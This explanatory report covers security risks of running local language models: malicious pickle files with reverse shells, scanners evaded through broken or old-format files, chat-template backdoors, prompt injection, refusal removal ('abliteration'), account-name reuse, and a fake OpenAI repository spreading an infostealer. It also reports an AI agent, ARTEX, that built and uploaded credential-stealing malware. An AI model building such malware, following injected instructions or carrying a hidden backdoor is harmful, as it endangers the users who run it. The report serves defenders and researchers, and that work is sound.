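# Security risks of running instruction-tuned and unverified language models locally

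## What runs when a language model runs on your own machine

A language model is a large set of learned numbers, called weights, that software uses to predict the next word of a text. Most people use one through a company's website, and the model runs on the company's computers. But several developers, including Google and DeepSeek, also publish weights, and anyone with enough memory can run such a model on a laptop or an office server. People usually download these models from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, by the security vendor Cyera, gives privacy, cost and control as the reasons people run models locally. The privacy argument is sound within limits, because a local model handles the user's data on hardware that the user controls (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety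 and security*).

A model is a set of numbers and does nothing until a program opens the file, does the arithmetic and reads the result. The program may then act on the result. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* describes a model as abstractly a stack of mathematical operations, but notes that in practice it runs inside code written in memory-unsafe languages, where a programming mistake can let bad data overwrite the program's own memory. Harm can therefore come from the file, the software that loads it, instructions packaged with the weights, or the text the model produces.

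### The same input, two kinds of model

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of books and web pages. In Rescorla's example, "four score and seven" most likely leads to "years". This stage produces a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. A second, much smaller round of training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests, holds a conversation and often uses other software.

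OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares the company's base model GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version it had trained further. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 replied with more requests to explain things to a six-year-old: gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon and took pictures. GPT-3's answer is a reasonable guess at what follows such a line on a web page, where the line could easily belong to a list of essay prompts. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment research, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

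Instruction tuning GPT-3 took less than 2% of the computation and data used in the first stage of training. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI trained the model on these examples and rankings. The company described the result as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out. A base model may be able to write a shell command or a phishing e-mail, but it will not reliably do so when asked in a plain sentence. After instruction tuning it often will, no matter who wrote the request.

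Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for its software library, stresses that all such models, chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An instruction-tuned model has simply learned from sequences laid out like a script, with special markers showing where the user's part ends and the assistant's begins. If the prompt omits the marker that opens the assistant's part, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

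### One request, from download to action

Google's guide to its Gemma 4 models shows how a local assistant can look up the weather when a user asks, "Hey, what's the weather in Tokyo right now?" The example uses Hugging Face's Python libraries. People who run models on their own machines more often use a program such as llama.cpp, but the request passes through the same stages in either.

Downloading and starting a model can take a single command. Willison's *llm-llama-server 0.2* gives one that downloads a 3.2-gigabyte copy of Google's earlier Gemma 3 and starts a server for it with tools enabled. The copy comes from Unsloth, a separate organisation, which quantised it (stored the weights at lower precision) so that it fits on smaller hardware. The user therefore relies on Unsloth as well as Google from the first step.

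Some models arrive as GGUF files, a format that packs together everything needed for local use. According to the specification from ggml, the software library the format was designed for, a GGUF file contains a header, named settings and a vocabulary, and then the weights. The settings can also include a chat template, described below. Other models come as safetensors, a format that stores weights as plain data, with small configuration files alongside. Older models may come as pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when a file is opened. With GGUF and safetensors, everything on the disk is inert at this point.

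**Loading.** An inference engine now opens the file, loads the weights, runs the model and parses its output. The common engines are llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM, each written by its own developers. A GGUF file only names the model's architecture, meaning the order in which to combine the weights, so the engine must already have the code to run it. The GGUF specification mentions storing the computation itself in the file as a future extension.

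That removes the easy route of attack that pickle offers, but a malicious file can still exploit flaws in the engine's code. The file specifies how many blocks of numbers to expect, how long each piece of text is and where each block starts, and whoever made the file chose those values. If the engine uses a false value without checking it, it can read or write memory where it should not.

**Chat template.** Next, the engine turns the conversation into the script-like text that the model learned from. It does this by running the chat template, a small program, usually written in Jinja, that came with the model. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a May 2026 guide from the developers of another engine, explains that Jinja has loops, conditions and variables, that Gemma's template is about 250 lines long, and that any chat application has to include an interpreter that runs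 such a script every time a new message comes in. The model's maker, or whoever last repackaged the file, wrote the template, so the engine is running code that neither the user nor the engine's developers wrote.

In Google's example, the user types only a question. The template puts markers around it and precedes it with a marker that opens the system's part, a sentence telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and a description of the weather tool. After the question, the template adds the marker that tells the model to begin. An ordinary chat window doesn't show these additions, so an altered template can carry hidden instructions.

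**Computation.** The engine splits this text into tokens and runs them through the weights to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The weights are data from whoever trained the model, and this is the only stage that "only a set of numbers" accurately describes. The arithmetic doesn't open files or network connections. Google warns at the top of its guide that a Gemma model "cannot execute code on its own".

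**Parsing.** For the Tokyo question, the numbers decode to a tool call, which is structured output requesting an action from the surrounding software. It consists of an opening marker, the name of the weather function, the argument "Tokyo, JP" and a closing marker. The user had written only "Tokyo". The model probably took the longer form from a matching sample in the tool's description. If so, text that the user never saw shaped the tool call, in this case harmlessly.

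The engine's developers usually write the code that recognises a tool call and extracts its parts. NobodyWho's guide shows three recent models with three incompatible notations and describes engine developers rushing to add a parser whenever a new model appears. llama.cpp's *Function Calling* explains that the program uses a dedicated handler if it recognises the template's format and a generic one otherwise. A file from a stranger therefore helps determine which part of the engine reads the model's output. Chromium's engineers work on the pessimistic assumption that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output.

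The last component is the agent harness, the software that carries out a model's tool calls and returns the results to it. Google's sample harness calls any function in the program that the model names. A comment in the code warns that this can be dangerous in production and recommends a fixed list of permitted tools. In the demonstration, the weather function always returns 15 degrees and sun. The harness adds this result to the conversation, and the model runs again and writes a sentence about pleasant weather in Tokyo.

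A weather lookup can do little damage, but Rescorla notes that other tools can run any command on the computer with the user's own permissions, and that the harness typically calls tools without notifying the user. llama.cpp's documentation includes an example tool named "python" whose single argument is the code to run. With a tool like that, text the model has just generated runs as a program on the user's machine. What the program does depends on the weights, the template, the user's request and anything else in the conversation.

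### What instruction tuning adds to the package

A base model needs no template or role markers because there is no conversation to format, and its output can go straight to the screen as more text. It also has no tool-call format, so it usually doesn't need a harness. An instruction-tuned package includes a template, role markers and a tool-call format, and its model has been trained to comply with instructions in the text.

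In practice, the distinction between base and instruction-tuned models is less clear. llama.cpp's documentation lists a template from a DeepSeek coding model with "Base" in its name, so a base model's package can also contain a template for the engine to run. The generic handler extends tool calls to any model, so a user could connect a base model to a "python" tool and, with some luck and a well-built prompt, get working calls out of it. A template and a tool connection can therefore accompany any model, but a base model lacks the training to treat a sentence as an order and answer it with a well-formed call. The effects of that training are stored in the weights.

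Users cannot always tell which kind of model they have. The GGUF naming convention has a place for words such as "Chat" or "Instruct", but it is meant to help human readers, and files don't have to follow it. According to NobodyWho's guide, GGUF also has no reliable flag for tool support, so engines search the template for the lines that would print tool descriptions.

### From the maker to the user

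Unsloth's role in the download above is typical. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company Pillar Security and Fujitsu's research arm, notes that model makers usually release full-precision weights and leave volunteers and small firms to produce the quantised files that people run. The paper reports a count from April 2026 of over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories. Cyera reports that quantised versions of a major release appear within days.

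Other people may modify a model between its original release and the copy a user downloads. A fine-tuner trains it further on new examples, to teach it a language or subject or to remove its refusals. A merger combines the weights of several models into one. A quantiser then shrinks the result. Each writes a new file and can change the weights, the template and the settings. For example, llama.cpp's list of templates includes one for a "Josiefied" and "abliterated" version of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct that a group called mlx-community published. "Abliterated" is slang for a model whose refusals someone has removed. The name alone points to the Qwen team at Alibaba, at least one person who altered their model, and a group that republished it.

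A model's provenance is the verifiable record of who made it, from what, and who has altered or repackaged it. GGUF has fields for the author, the organisation, the person who quantised the model and any number of parent models, and the specification recommends using them to trace a modified model to its source. But these fields are plain text filled in by whoever writes the file, so a forger can enter "Google", and the fields alone don't verify where a model came from. People instead rely on download counts, which Fogel and colleagues describe as an informal signal of safety.

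The user also cannot verify a quantised copy with the standard test, which is to compare its hash with the original's. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. Quantisation changes nearly every number in the model, so an honest copy fails to match just as a malicious one would. Even if a model carries a famous name, it is unverified unless the user has confirmed both who made it and that it is what the maker released.

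### Three attackers

Three sorts of attacker can exploit this arrangement, and they need very different kinds of access.

One kind of attacker alters the package by changing something in a legitimate model's file and uploading it again under a plausible name. In the version that Fogel and colleagues study, the attacker replaces only the chat template, leaving the weights, the training data and the victim's computer untouched. Hiding code in a pickle file is another attack of this kind. These attacks require few resources, and a reliable record of the model's provenance would counter them directly by exposing the change.

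Another attacker trains the model, either as its original maker or by fine-tuning it later, and can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition is met. Rescorla acknowledges that users can at least download and test a local model, whereas the operator of a remote one can change it at will or target particular customers. But he sees no practical way to tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and a model might behave well in every test and badly in use. An attacker can also plant material on the web for an honest developer to collect as training data, without ever handling the model. Provenance helps less against these attacks, because a dishonest maker can still sign a file and an honest one may not know what was in the data.

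The remaining attacker only supplies text. Prompt injection is the placing of text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page or an e-mail that contains instructions meant for the model. The attack works even when the model has no backdoor and its file is genuine, because the user's request and the material to be processed reach the model as one stream of tokens, and the markers between them do not reliably keep the two apart. Rescorla gives the example of a research paper containing a line that tells the model to give it the top mark. The attacker has to get text into the model's input each time, whereas an altered template or a backdoor remains after a restart.

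A model of unknown origin therefore exposes the user to whoever packaged it and whoever trained it, but its origin does not in itself affect prompt injection. Chromium's guidelines also separate these risks. Under them, a model of verified provenance counts as being as safe as the rest of Chrome's code, but where it may run still depends on what it does and how safe its input is.

### How llama.cpp defines an untrusted model

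As of March 2026, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* counts models "created by unknown developers or utilizing data obtained from unknown sources" as untrusted. It says users should run these only in a sandbox, an environment such as a container or virtual machine that limits what a program can reach. It adds that trust "is not binary" and that no reliable method exists for detecting a malicious model.

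Taken literally, the definition's clause about unknown sources would make most downloadable models untrusted, including those from large companies. Rescorla distinguishes models with public weights from the smaller group whose whole training procedure is also public. Outside that smaller group, users can seldom know where all the data came from. The policy is less clear about repackaged models. When a stranger publishes a quantised copy of a well-known company's model, the model's creator is known, but the definition doesn't specify whether the stranger also counts as a developer.

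The definition also affects who bears the risk. In January 2026 the project merged a revision, ngxson's *security* (2026), that narrowed what it accepts as a vulnerability. Under the March text, nothing in the section on using llama.cpp securely counts as a vulnerability, and that section includes the warning about untrusted models. Flaws in the core code can still be reported, but the user is responsible for the decision to run a doubtful model.

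The definition doesn't mention instruction tuning, so an untrusted base model gets the same warning as an untrusted instruction-tuned one. Chromium's guidelines likewise sort models by their provenance, operations and input, not by whether they follow instructions. The nearest thing to a ranking is a 2022 statement by OpenAI, which popularised instruction tuning, that models trained to follow instructions "may become more susceptible to misuse if instructed to produce unsafe outputs". OpenAI added that a solution would require models to refuse some requests. Its concern was users who ask for harmful things, which is a different problem from outsiders who attack the user. Fogel and colleagues come closer to the problem of outside attacks when they suggest that whatever makes a model reliably helpful may also make it easier to exploit through hidden instructions.

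The view that instruction-tuned models are riskier than base models is therefore an inference from how the models work, and neither llama.cpp nor Chromium has made it a rule. Cases and experiments can test two predictions that follow from it. Instruction tuning should make no difference when a malicious file exploits the program that loads it, because the harm occurs before the model generates any text. It should matter most when the attack depends on the model reading a sentence and acting on it.

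## Model files that run code when they are loaded

Loading a pickle file can run code that gives an attacker control of the computer before the model produces any output. Security companies and independent researchers have reported such files on Hugging Face since at least early 2024. Some were demonstrations and some appear malicious, but in several cases the intent is unclear.

### Why opening a pickle file can run a program

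A model in memory is a set of nested Python objects: layers, settings and large blocks of numbers. Python's pickle module saves these objects as a list of instructions for rebuilding them, and Python carries out those instructions in order when it loads the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the component that does this as a small virtual machine inside Python. Most of the instructions are routine, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list, but a pickle file can also import a Python function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file.

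Legitimate model files need to be able to call functions when they are loaded. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library that saves a block of numbers as a reference to a function that reads weights from disk. When someone loads the model, Python calls the function and puts the result where the block belongs. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can name. If a file names a Python function that passes commands to the operating system and supplies a command, that command runs when someone loads the file.

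Pickle is designed to work this way, so there is no bug to fix. Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about it to 2011. Pickle spread anyway because it can save almost any Python object, and PyTorch, the main library for developing models, adopted it. An attacker can add the extra instructions to the file of a working model. The model still loads normally, so its owner sees no sign that anything else has happened.

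### The reverse shells of 2024 and 2025

A shell is a program that carries out typed commands. To use one on somebody else's computer, an attacker would normally have to connect from outside, and firewalls and home routers block most such attempts. A reverse shell gets around this by having the victim's computer connect to a server that the attacker controls and accept commands from it. The attacker can then read files, copy passwords or install software with the permissions of whoever loaded the model.

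*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, a 2024 report by JFrog, describes an early case. JFrog is a security vendor that scans new uploads to the hub several times a day. A new user called baller423 had uploaded a PyTorch model named goober2. When loaded, its pickle file opened a reverse shell, using separate code for Windows and for other systems. The model soon disappeared from the hub, but JFrog then found the same code in more uploads, pointing to different servers. One of these uploads, baller13, carried a warning not to download it.

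To find out what the uploader wanted, JFrog set up a honeypot, an isolated machine with fake credentials and the kind of software a data scientist would have. The honeypot connected to the attacker's server, but nobody sent a command, and the connection dropped after a day.

JFrog suspected that researchers or AI practitioners were behind the uploads. The server address in goober2 belonged to a South Korean research network, and a real attacker has little reason to tell people to stay away. But researchers usually prove their point with something harmless, such as opening the calculator, and this code gave a real server full control of the machine. Users had also reported another model from the uploader of baller13 as dangerous. JFrog took that to mean these users were victims, though they could have spotted the code without running it.

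The same doubt applies to JFrog's total. The company counted around 100 models with what it called real, harmful payloads, but its report also says that most "malicious" payloads come from researchers and bug hunters with seemingly legitimate purposes. According to an Ars Technica article, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, JFrog's researchers described 10 of the roughly 100 as "truly malicious", meaning they compromised the user's security. Ten is the better figure for attacks in that period, although it is based on what the code did and doesn't establish who uploaded it.

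In February 2025 another vendor, ReversingLabs, reported two more models with reverse shells and called the technique "nullifAI". Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not marked either as unsafe. Picklescan checks pickle files against a list of dangerous functions, and these files used such functions without disguising them. It missed them because both files were broken, with invalid data shortly after the harmful instructions.

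Python carries out each instruction in a model file as it reads it, so by the time it reaches a damaged part and reports an error, the earlier instructions have already run. Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so when it reached the damage, it stopped with an error and didn't warn about any dangerous functions in the file.

ReversingLabs confirmed this by making a harmless file that wrote a line of text to disk when loaded. Picklescan flagged the intact file. When the researchers damaged a copy near its end, Picklescan reported only an error, but loading the copy still wrote the text.

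The two models probably did little harm. Their makers had compressed them in an unusual format, which likely helped them get past the scanner but also kept PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them. They did not imitate any well-known model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a new method. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of ReversingLabs' report on 20 January and changed Picklescan to catch threats in broken files.

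### The uploads of 2026

A year later, someone disguised a malicious upload more carefully. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), published on the researcher Hala Ali's website, documents an upload from March whose settings file described a 24-layer model of Alibaba's Qwen2 type. The settings let Hugging Face's own library load it like any other model. The repository, the folder that holds a model's files on the hub, had a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file with a reverse shell in place of weights. The report estimates that a real model with those settings would need about 300 megabytes, some 30,000 times as much.

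The reverse shell's command was stored in the file as readable text, but when Ali reported the upload three days after it appeared, every scanner on the hub had either found no issue or not yet finished. The uploader had packed the file in an old PyTorch format that PyTorch could still open but scanners skipped or failed to read. Academic researchers had already published this weakness, and according to the report, the upload was the first confirmed use of it on a real platform.

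The page showed 108 downloads by then, but that count doesn't measure how many people loaded the file. The uploader's purpose is also uncertain. The disguise suggests an attack, but the organisation's name included "Testing", and its 12 changes in two days look like someone trying things out.

*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes another case, found in May. The repository's name presented it as a test of LoRA weights, small add-ons that adjust an existing model. When Ali loaded the files in a controlled environment, they ran commands to identify the user and the machine, read system files, collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys) and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already flagged the upload as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. JFrog had described the same policy two years earlier, when Hugging Face warned users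 about suspicious pickle files and left the decision to them.

The clearest case of intended theft dates from 24 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a summary of JFrog's research, describes a fake fine-tuned Llama model that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, built and uploaded. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent. The fake model included two pickle files that collected passwords and keys, along with loader code and a chat template meant to do further harm. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had reached anyone else.

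### Listing what is forbidden, or what is allowed

Picklescan relies mainly on a denylist, a list of functions that a file must not use. Such a list is always incomplete because Python and its add-on libraries offer so many ways to run a command. JFrog showed this in 2024 by uploading a test model that ran code through a function Hugging Face's scanner didn't check.

PyTorch's restricted loader instead uses an allowlist, a short list of functions that ordinary PyTorch models need, and rejects any file that calls for anything else. PyTorch added the loader in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. According to ThreatRoundup, that default blocks the pickle files in the November model. It would probably have blocked the fake Qwen2 model too, since that file also depended on a function outside the list.

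The restricted loader also rejects many legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15%), at least one model used a function the loader blocks. Those repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in one month.

People turn the protection off when it stops a legitimate model from loading. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, disable the restricted loader in their own code because their models need functions it blocks. One flair model with over a million downloads also triggers a warning from Hugging Face's scanner. Kellas and colleagues had to read the instructions in the model file and the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless, and few users will do that before every download.

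PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, replaces the single allowlist with one for each library. It analyzes the library's source code, starting from the definition of the model, to identify which kinds of object the model can contain, either directly or inside other objects. This produces a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For one popular library, the lists have 1,087 and 61 entries. Generating them takes a median of 14 seconds and needs repeating only when the library changes.

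PickleBall then loads the file. If the file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Many models contain unneeded training records, and the placeholders let these models load without running unlisted functions.

The researchers compared four defences on 336 files, 252 benign and 84 malicious. They collected 82 of the malicious files from earlier scans of Hugging Face and made the other two themselves.

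| Defence | How it decides | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Benign files flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for forbidden system calls | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permits one fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permits a separate list for each library | 0 | 51 |

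The restricted loader loaded every benign model from 12 of the 16 libraries and refused every model from the other four, which accounted for all 95 of its failures. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95, including 17 of 18 flair models, but failed to load two models that the restricted loader had accepted. It loaded only 15 of 51 models from the newer version of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, mainly because the YOLO files refer to the same parts of the library by inconsistent names.

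PickleBall blocked every malicious file in its tests, but nobody had designed those files to defeat it. An attacker who knew which functions it permits could try to combine them into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out. They also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

### Two scanner studies from 2026

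A scanner that judges functions by name cannot reliably judge those with both safe and harmful uses. Loading a YOLO model, for example, calls a standard Python function that looks up a named part of an object. The function helps rebuild the model, but an attacker can use it as a step towards running a command. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by examining what a file does with each function.

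DITTO uses the normal loading software to find the pickle data, so it doesn't overlook files in unusual packaging. It then simulates the instructions, recording the risky ones without performing them, and discards the routine steps. For one malicious file, this cut the record from 258 steps to two. A language model then classifies the remaining steps as ordinary loading or an attack.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. It caught all 92 and raised an average of seven false alarms per run over three runs. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.966, where 1 is perfect. The best existing scanner scored 0.776. Picklescan caught every malicious file it could scan but flagged 28.7% of the benign ones. ModelScan failed to scan about a fifth of the collection. DITTO took about four seconds per file, while the others took a fraction of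 a second.

The results depend heavily on which language model does the judging. When Qin and colleagues replaced their default, a DeepSeek model, with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those 24 were mostly obvious demonstrations, such as printing a message, but the code still ran. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no mistakes. The design also exposes the judge to prompt injection, because its input includes text written by the attacker. The researchers tried one such attack and it failed, which is encouraging but preliminary.

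In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) took 1,000 benign text-generation models from Hugging Face and added harmful code to each in three different ways, making 3,000 malicious files. They ran five open-source defences on every file, and 48.5% of the 15,000 checks failed to detect the attack. The scanners Picklescan and ModelScan missed every malicious file. Fickling caught them all but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 untouched models, so its warnings would be of little use in practice.

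The most effective variant evaded 63% of checks, and the restricted loader stopped only 39 of its 1,000 files. A sample the researchers uploaded to Hugging Face got past all five of the hub's scanners. However, this variant works only if the victim first installs an extra Python package from the attacker, which tampers with something the loader trusts. Installing that package already gives the attacker a way to run code, so the model file mostly helps to hide the attack. The other two variants work only if the victim turns off the restricted loader.

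Both conditions are plausible, since some legitimate models come with the same instructions. Pradhan and colleagues found files listing packages to install in 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. The laboratory results show that a clean scan doesn't guarantee a file is safe, but they don't show that criminals use the method. A user who leaves the restricted loader on and declines to install unfamiliar packages avoids all three variants.

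### Storing only the numbers

A file in the safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, cannot name a function for the loading program to look up or call, so the format does not rely on scanners to catch malicious files. Kellas and colleagues describe it as secure and cite two independent audits.

A safe weight format protects only the file that uses it. A repository can contain safe weights next to custom Python code that runs if the user permits it. Many repositories also keep the old pickle file after converting the model. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories offering both formats accounted for 1.7 billion downloads a month.

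People who modify a model may also add pickle files to it. The makers of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 released their weights as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of all three with an added pickle file recording the training settings. Users don't need that file to chat with the model, so a cautious user can avoid downloading it, or at least leave it unopened.

### How common the files and the attacks are

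In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues surveyed 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in 44.9% of them. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 929, or 9.3%. The first figure covers popular models of any age and the second only new ones, so the difference doesn't measure a fall in pickle use over time. Together the figures suggest that most developers of new models have moved to other formats, while many older pickle files are still in use.

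Malicious files are much rarer, and estimates of how rare vary. Pradhan and colleagues cite one scan that found 91 malicious models among some 760,000, or roughly one in 8,000, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. Qin and colleagues inspected 706 recent pickle files from popular repositories by hand, including all 21 that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, and found none that were malicious. However, the uploads described above came from obscure accounts, and a sample of popular models would miss most of those.

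*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's database had flagged by January 2026. These would make up about half a percent of the 3,273,389 public model repositories that Düzgün (2026) counted that November in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. But the flags come from scanners, which also flag many harmless files. The flagged models include a sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads.

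Nguyen and colleagues focused more on what developers do with flagged models. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in the code of at least one open-source project. They saw no sign that developers checked where a model came from in the recurring patterns of use they extracted from that code, and developers often switched off the loader's safety settings. Even if few of these models are malicious, the same habits would let a malicious one through.

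### Why tuning makes no difference here

These attacks don't depend on anything a model has learned. The fake Qwen2 upload contained no weights. Its settings file named an architecture that Alibaba's base and instruction-tuned Qwen2 models share, so a victim looking for either would have opened the same reverse shell. Image recognisers and sentiment classifiers, which don't follow instructions, are also distributed as pickle files and are just as exposed. Choosing a base model over an instruction-tuned one therefore gives no protection against these attacks.

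Instruction tuning could still affect how many people download a malicious file, because more people want a model they can talk to. The uploader of the November fake put "tuned" in its name. But once a victim has downloaded the file, the outcome depends on its format, who wrote it and how the loading program is set up.

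## The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 and how a model's origin can be checked

An attacker who can persuade someone to run a script doesn't need to hide anything in a model file. In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May an account called Open-OSS had put a copycat on Hugging Face that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The main source on the case is *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) by HiddenLayer, the security vendor that reported the fake.

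### A copied page and a script to run

The fake repository's page copied OpenAI's model card, the document that describes a model and its uses, almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's genuine PDF. The only significant difference was that its instructions told users to download the whole repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

The loader began with harmless decoy code, including a dummy model, an invented dataset and fake training output. It then called a function named as if it ran a checksum test, which checks that files are intact. The function instead fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. If anything failed, the user saw no error. This step always failed on Linux and macOS, so the attack worked only on Windows.

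The command downloaded another script, which requested administrator rights through the usual Windows prompt and set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the file it would download next. That file was an infostealer, a program that collects valuable data and sends it to the attacker. It took saved browser passwords and cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, login details for remote servers, and screenshots.

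HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine rather than try to clean it, and to use another device to change every password stored on it. Users also had to end their open sessions, because a stolen session cookie can let a thief into an account without a password or a second login step.

Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. By then it had reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had usernames made of a first name, a last name and digits, 153 had usernames made of an adjective, a noun and digits, and ten fitted neither pattern.

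That is good evidence that someone automated the likes. HiddenLayer did not publish a similar breakdown of the downloads, but a program can easily raise a download count by fetching the same files repeatedly. Downloading the files also did not infect a machine by itself, since the victim had to run the script on Windows. HiddenLayer did not estimate how many people did.

It is also uncertain who ran the operation. In April, one of its servers distributed a different program, which contacted an address known from a campaign to spread the remote-control malware ValleyRAT. According to The Hacker News (2026), researchers attribute ValleyRAT only to the Chinese hacking group Silver Fox. HiddenLayer called the two campaigns "possibly linked", and a shared server doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

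### Why modified models make good cover

Some accounts that liked the fake repository also followed the user anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. Their loaders were nearly identical to the fake's and fetched a command from the same address. Five had "GGUF" in their names. Of these, one was presented as a merge of other models, one as an "uncensored" Gemma, and one as a Qwen model distilled from Claude, that is, trained on Claude's answers. The sixth used the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

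Users can recognise a fake official release by its account name, because OpenAI publishes its models under "openai". The name helps much less with a modified model, because the people who honestly quantise or merge models are often strangers too. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who adapt and redistribute models "now steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run".

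Some of these models have no official version. Google doesn't offer a Gemma with its refusals removed, and Alibaba doesn't offer a Qwen trained on Claude's answers. Anyone who wants one has to trust whoever made it. Technical terms like "merged" and "distilled" also discourage questions, since few users know what files such a model should come with.

The Python loader in the five GGUF repositories was a warning sign, because an inference engine such as llama.cpp opens a GGUF file directly and the user does not need to run a script from the repository.

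### What "uncensored" means

Developers train most instruction-tuned models to refuse some requests. "Abliteration" removes much of this behaviour by finding the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story on WXXI News from May 2026, reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. One reason for the increase is a tool called Heretic, which needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes.

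Some uncensored models are popular. In June 2026, a Hugging Face listing showed 437,000 downloads for an "uncensored" Gemma 4 model, 61,900 for a Qwen3.6 model made with Heretic, and about 5,000 for an abliterated Gemma.

Removing a model's refusals changes how it responds to dangerous requests but doesn't put malicious code in its files. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. The main danger in that case is to other people, whereas the anthfu repositories endangered whoever downloaded them.

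People can have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety systems blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The company then used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. GLM-5.2 is not abliterated, but the same problem can lead security researchers to look for an abliterated model.

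The count of 6,000 therefore measures how many models have had their refusals removed, not how many repositories contain malware. Someone faces both risks when they search for an uncensored model, find only unknown publishers and follow one publisher's instructions to run a script.

### Abandoned account names

A familiar account name can be misleading because someone else may now control the account. Programs usually download a Hugging Face model by its account name and model name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, showed that after an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the name.

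They give the fictional example of DentalAI, which publishes a model called toothfAIry that finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that download the model stop working, and their developers have a chance to notice. But if another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working.

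If the buyer then deletes the old account, an attacker can register "DentalAI" and upload a malicious model named toothfAIry. Because the new upload takes precedence over the redirect, every program that still uses the old name downloads the attacker's model, and its users see no interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two commercial services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both still offered models whose publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each service, they registered one abandoned name and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When the services deployed the models, the researchers gained access to the environments running them. On Google's service, the environment was a dedicated container with limited reach.

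The researchers told Google about the method in February 2025, and Google now scans every day for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. But the researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names an attacker could claim. Their tests were demonstrations, and they reported no case of criminals using the method.

### Code that a model is allowed to run

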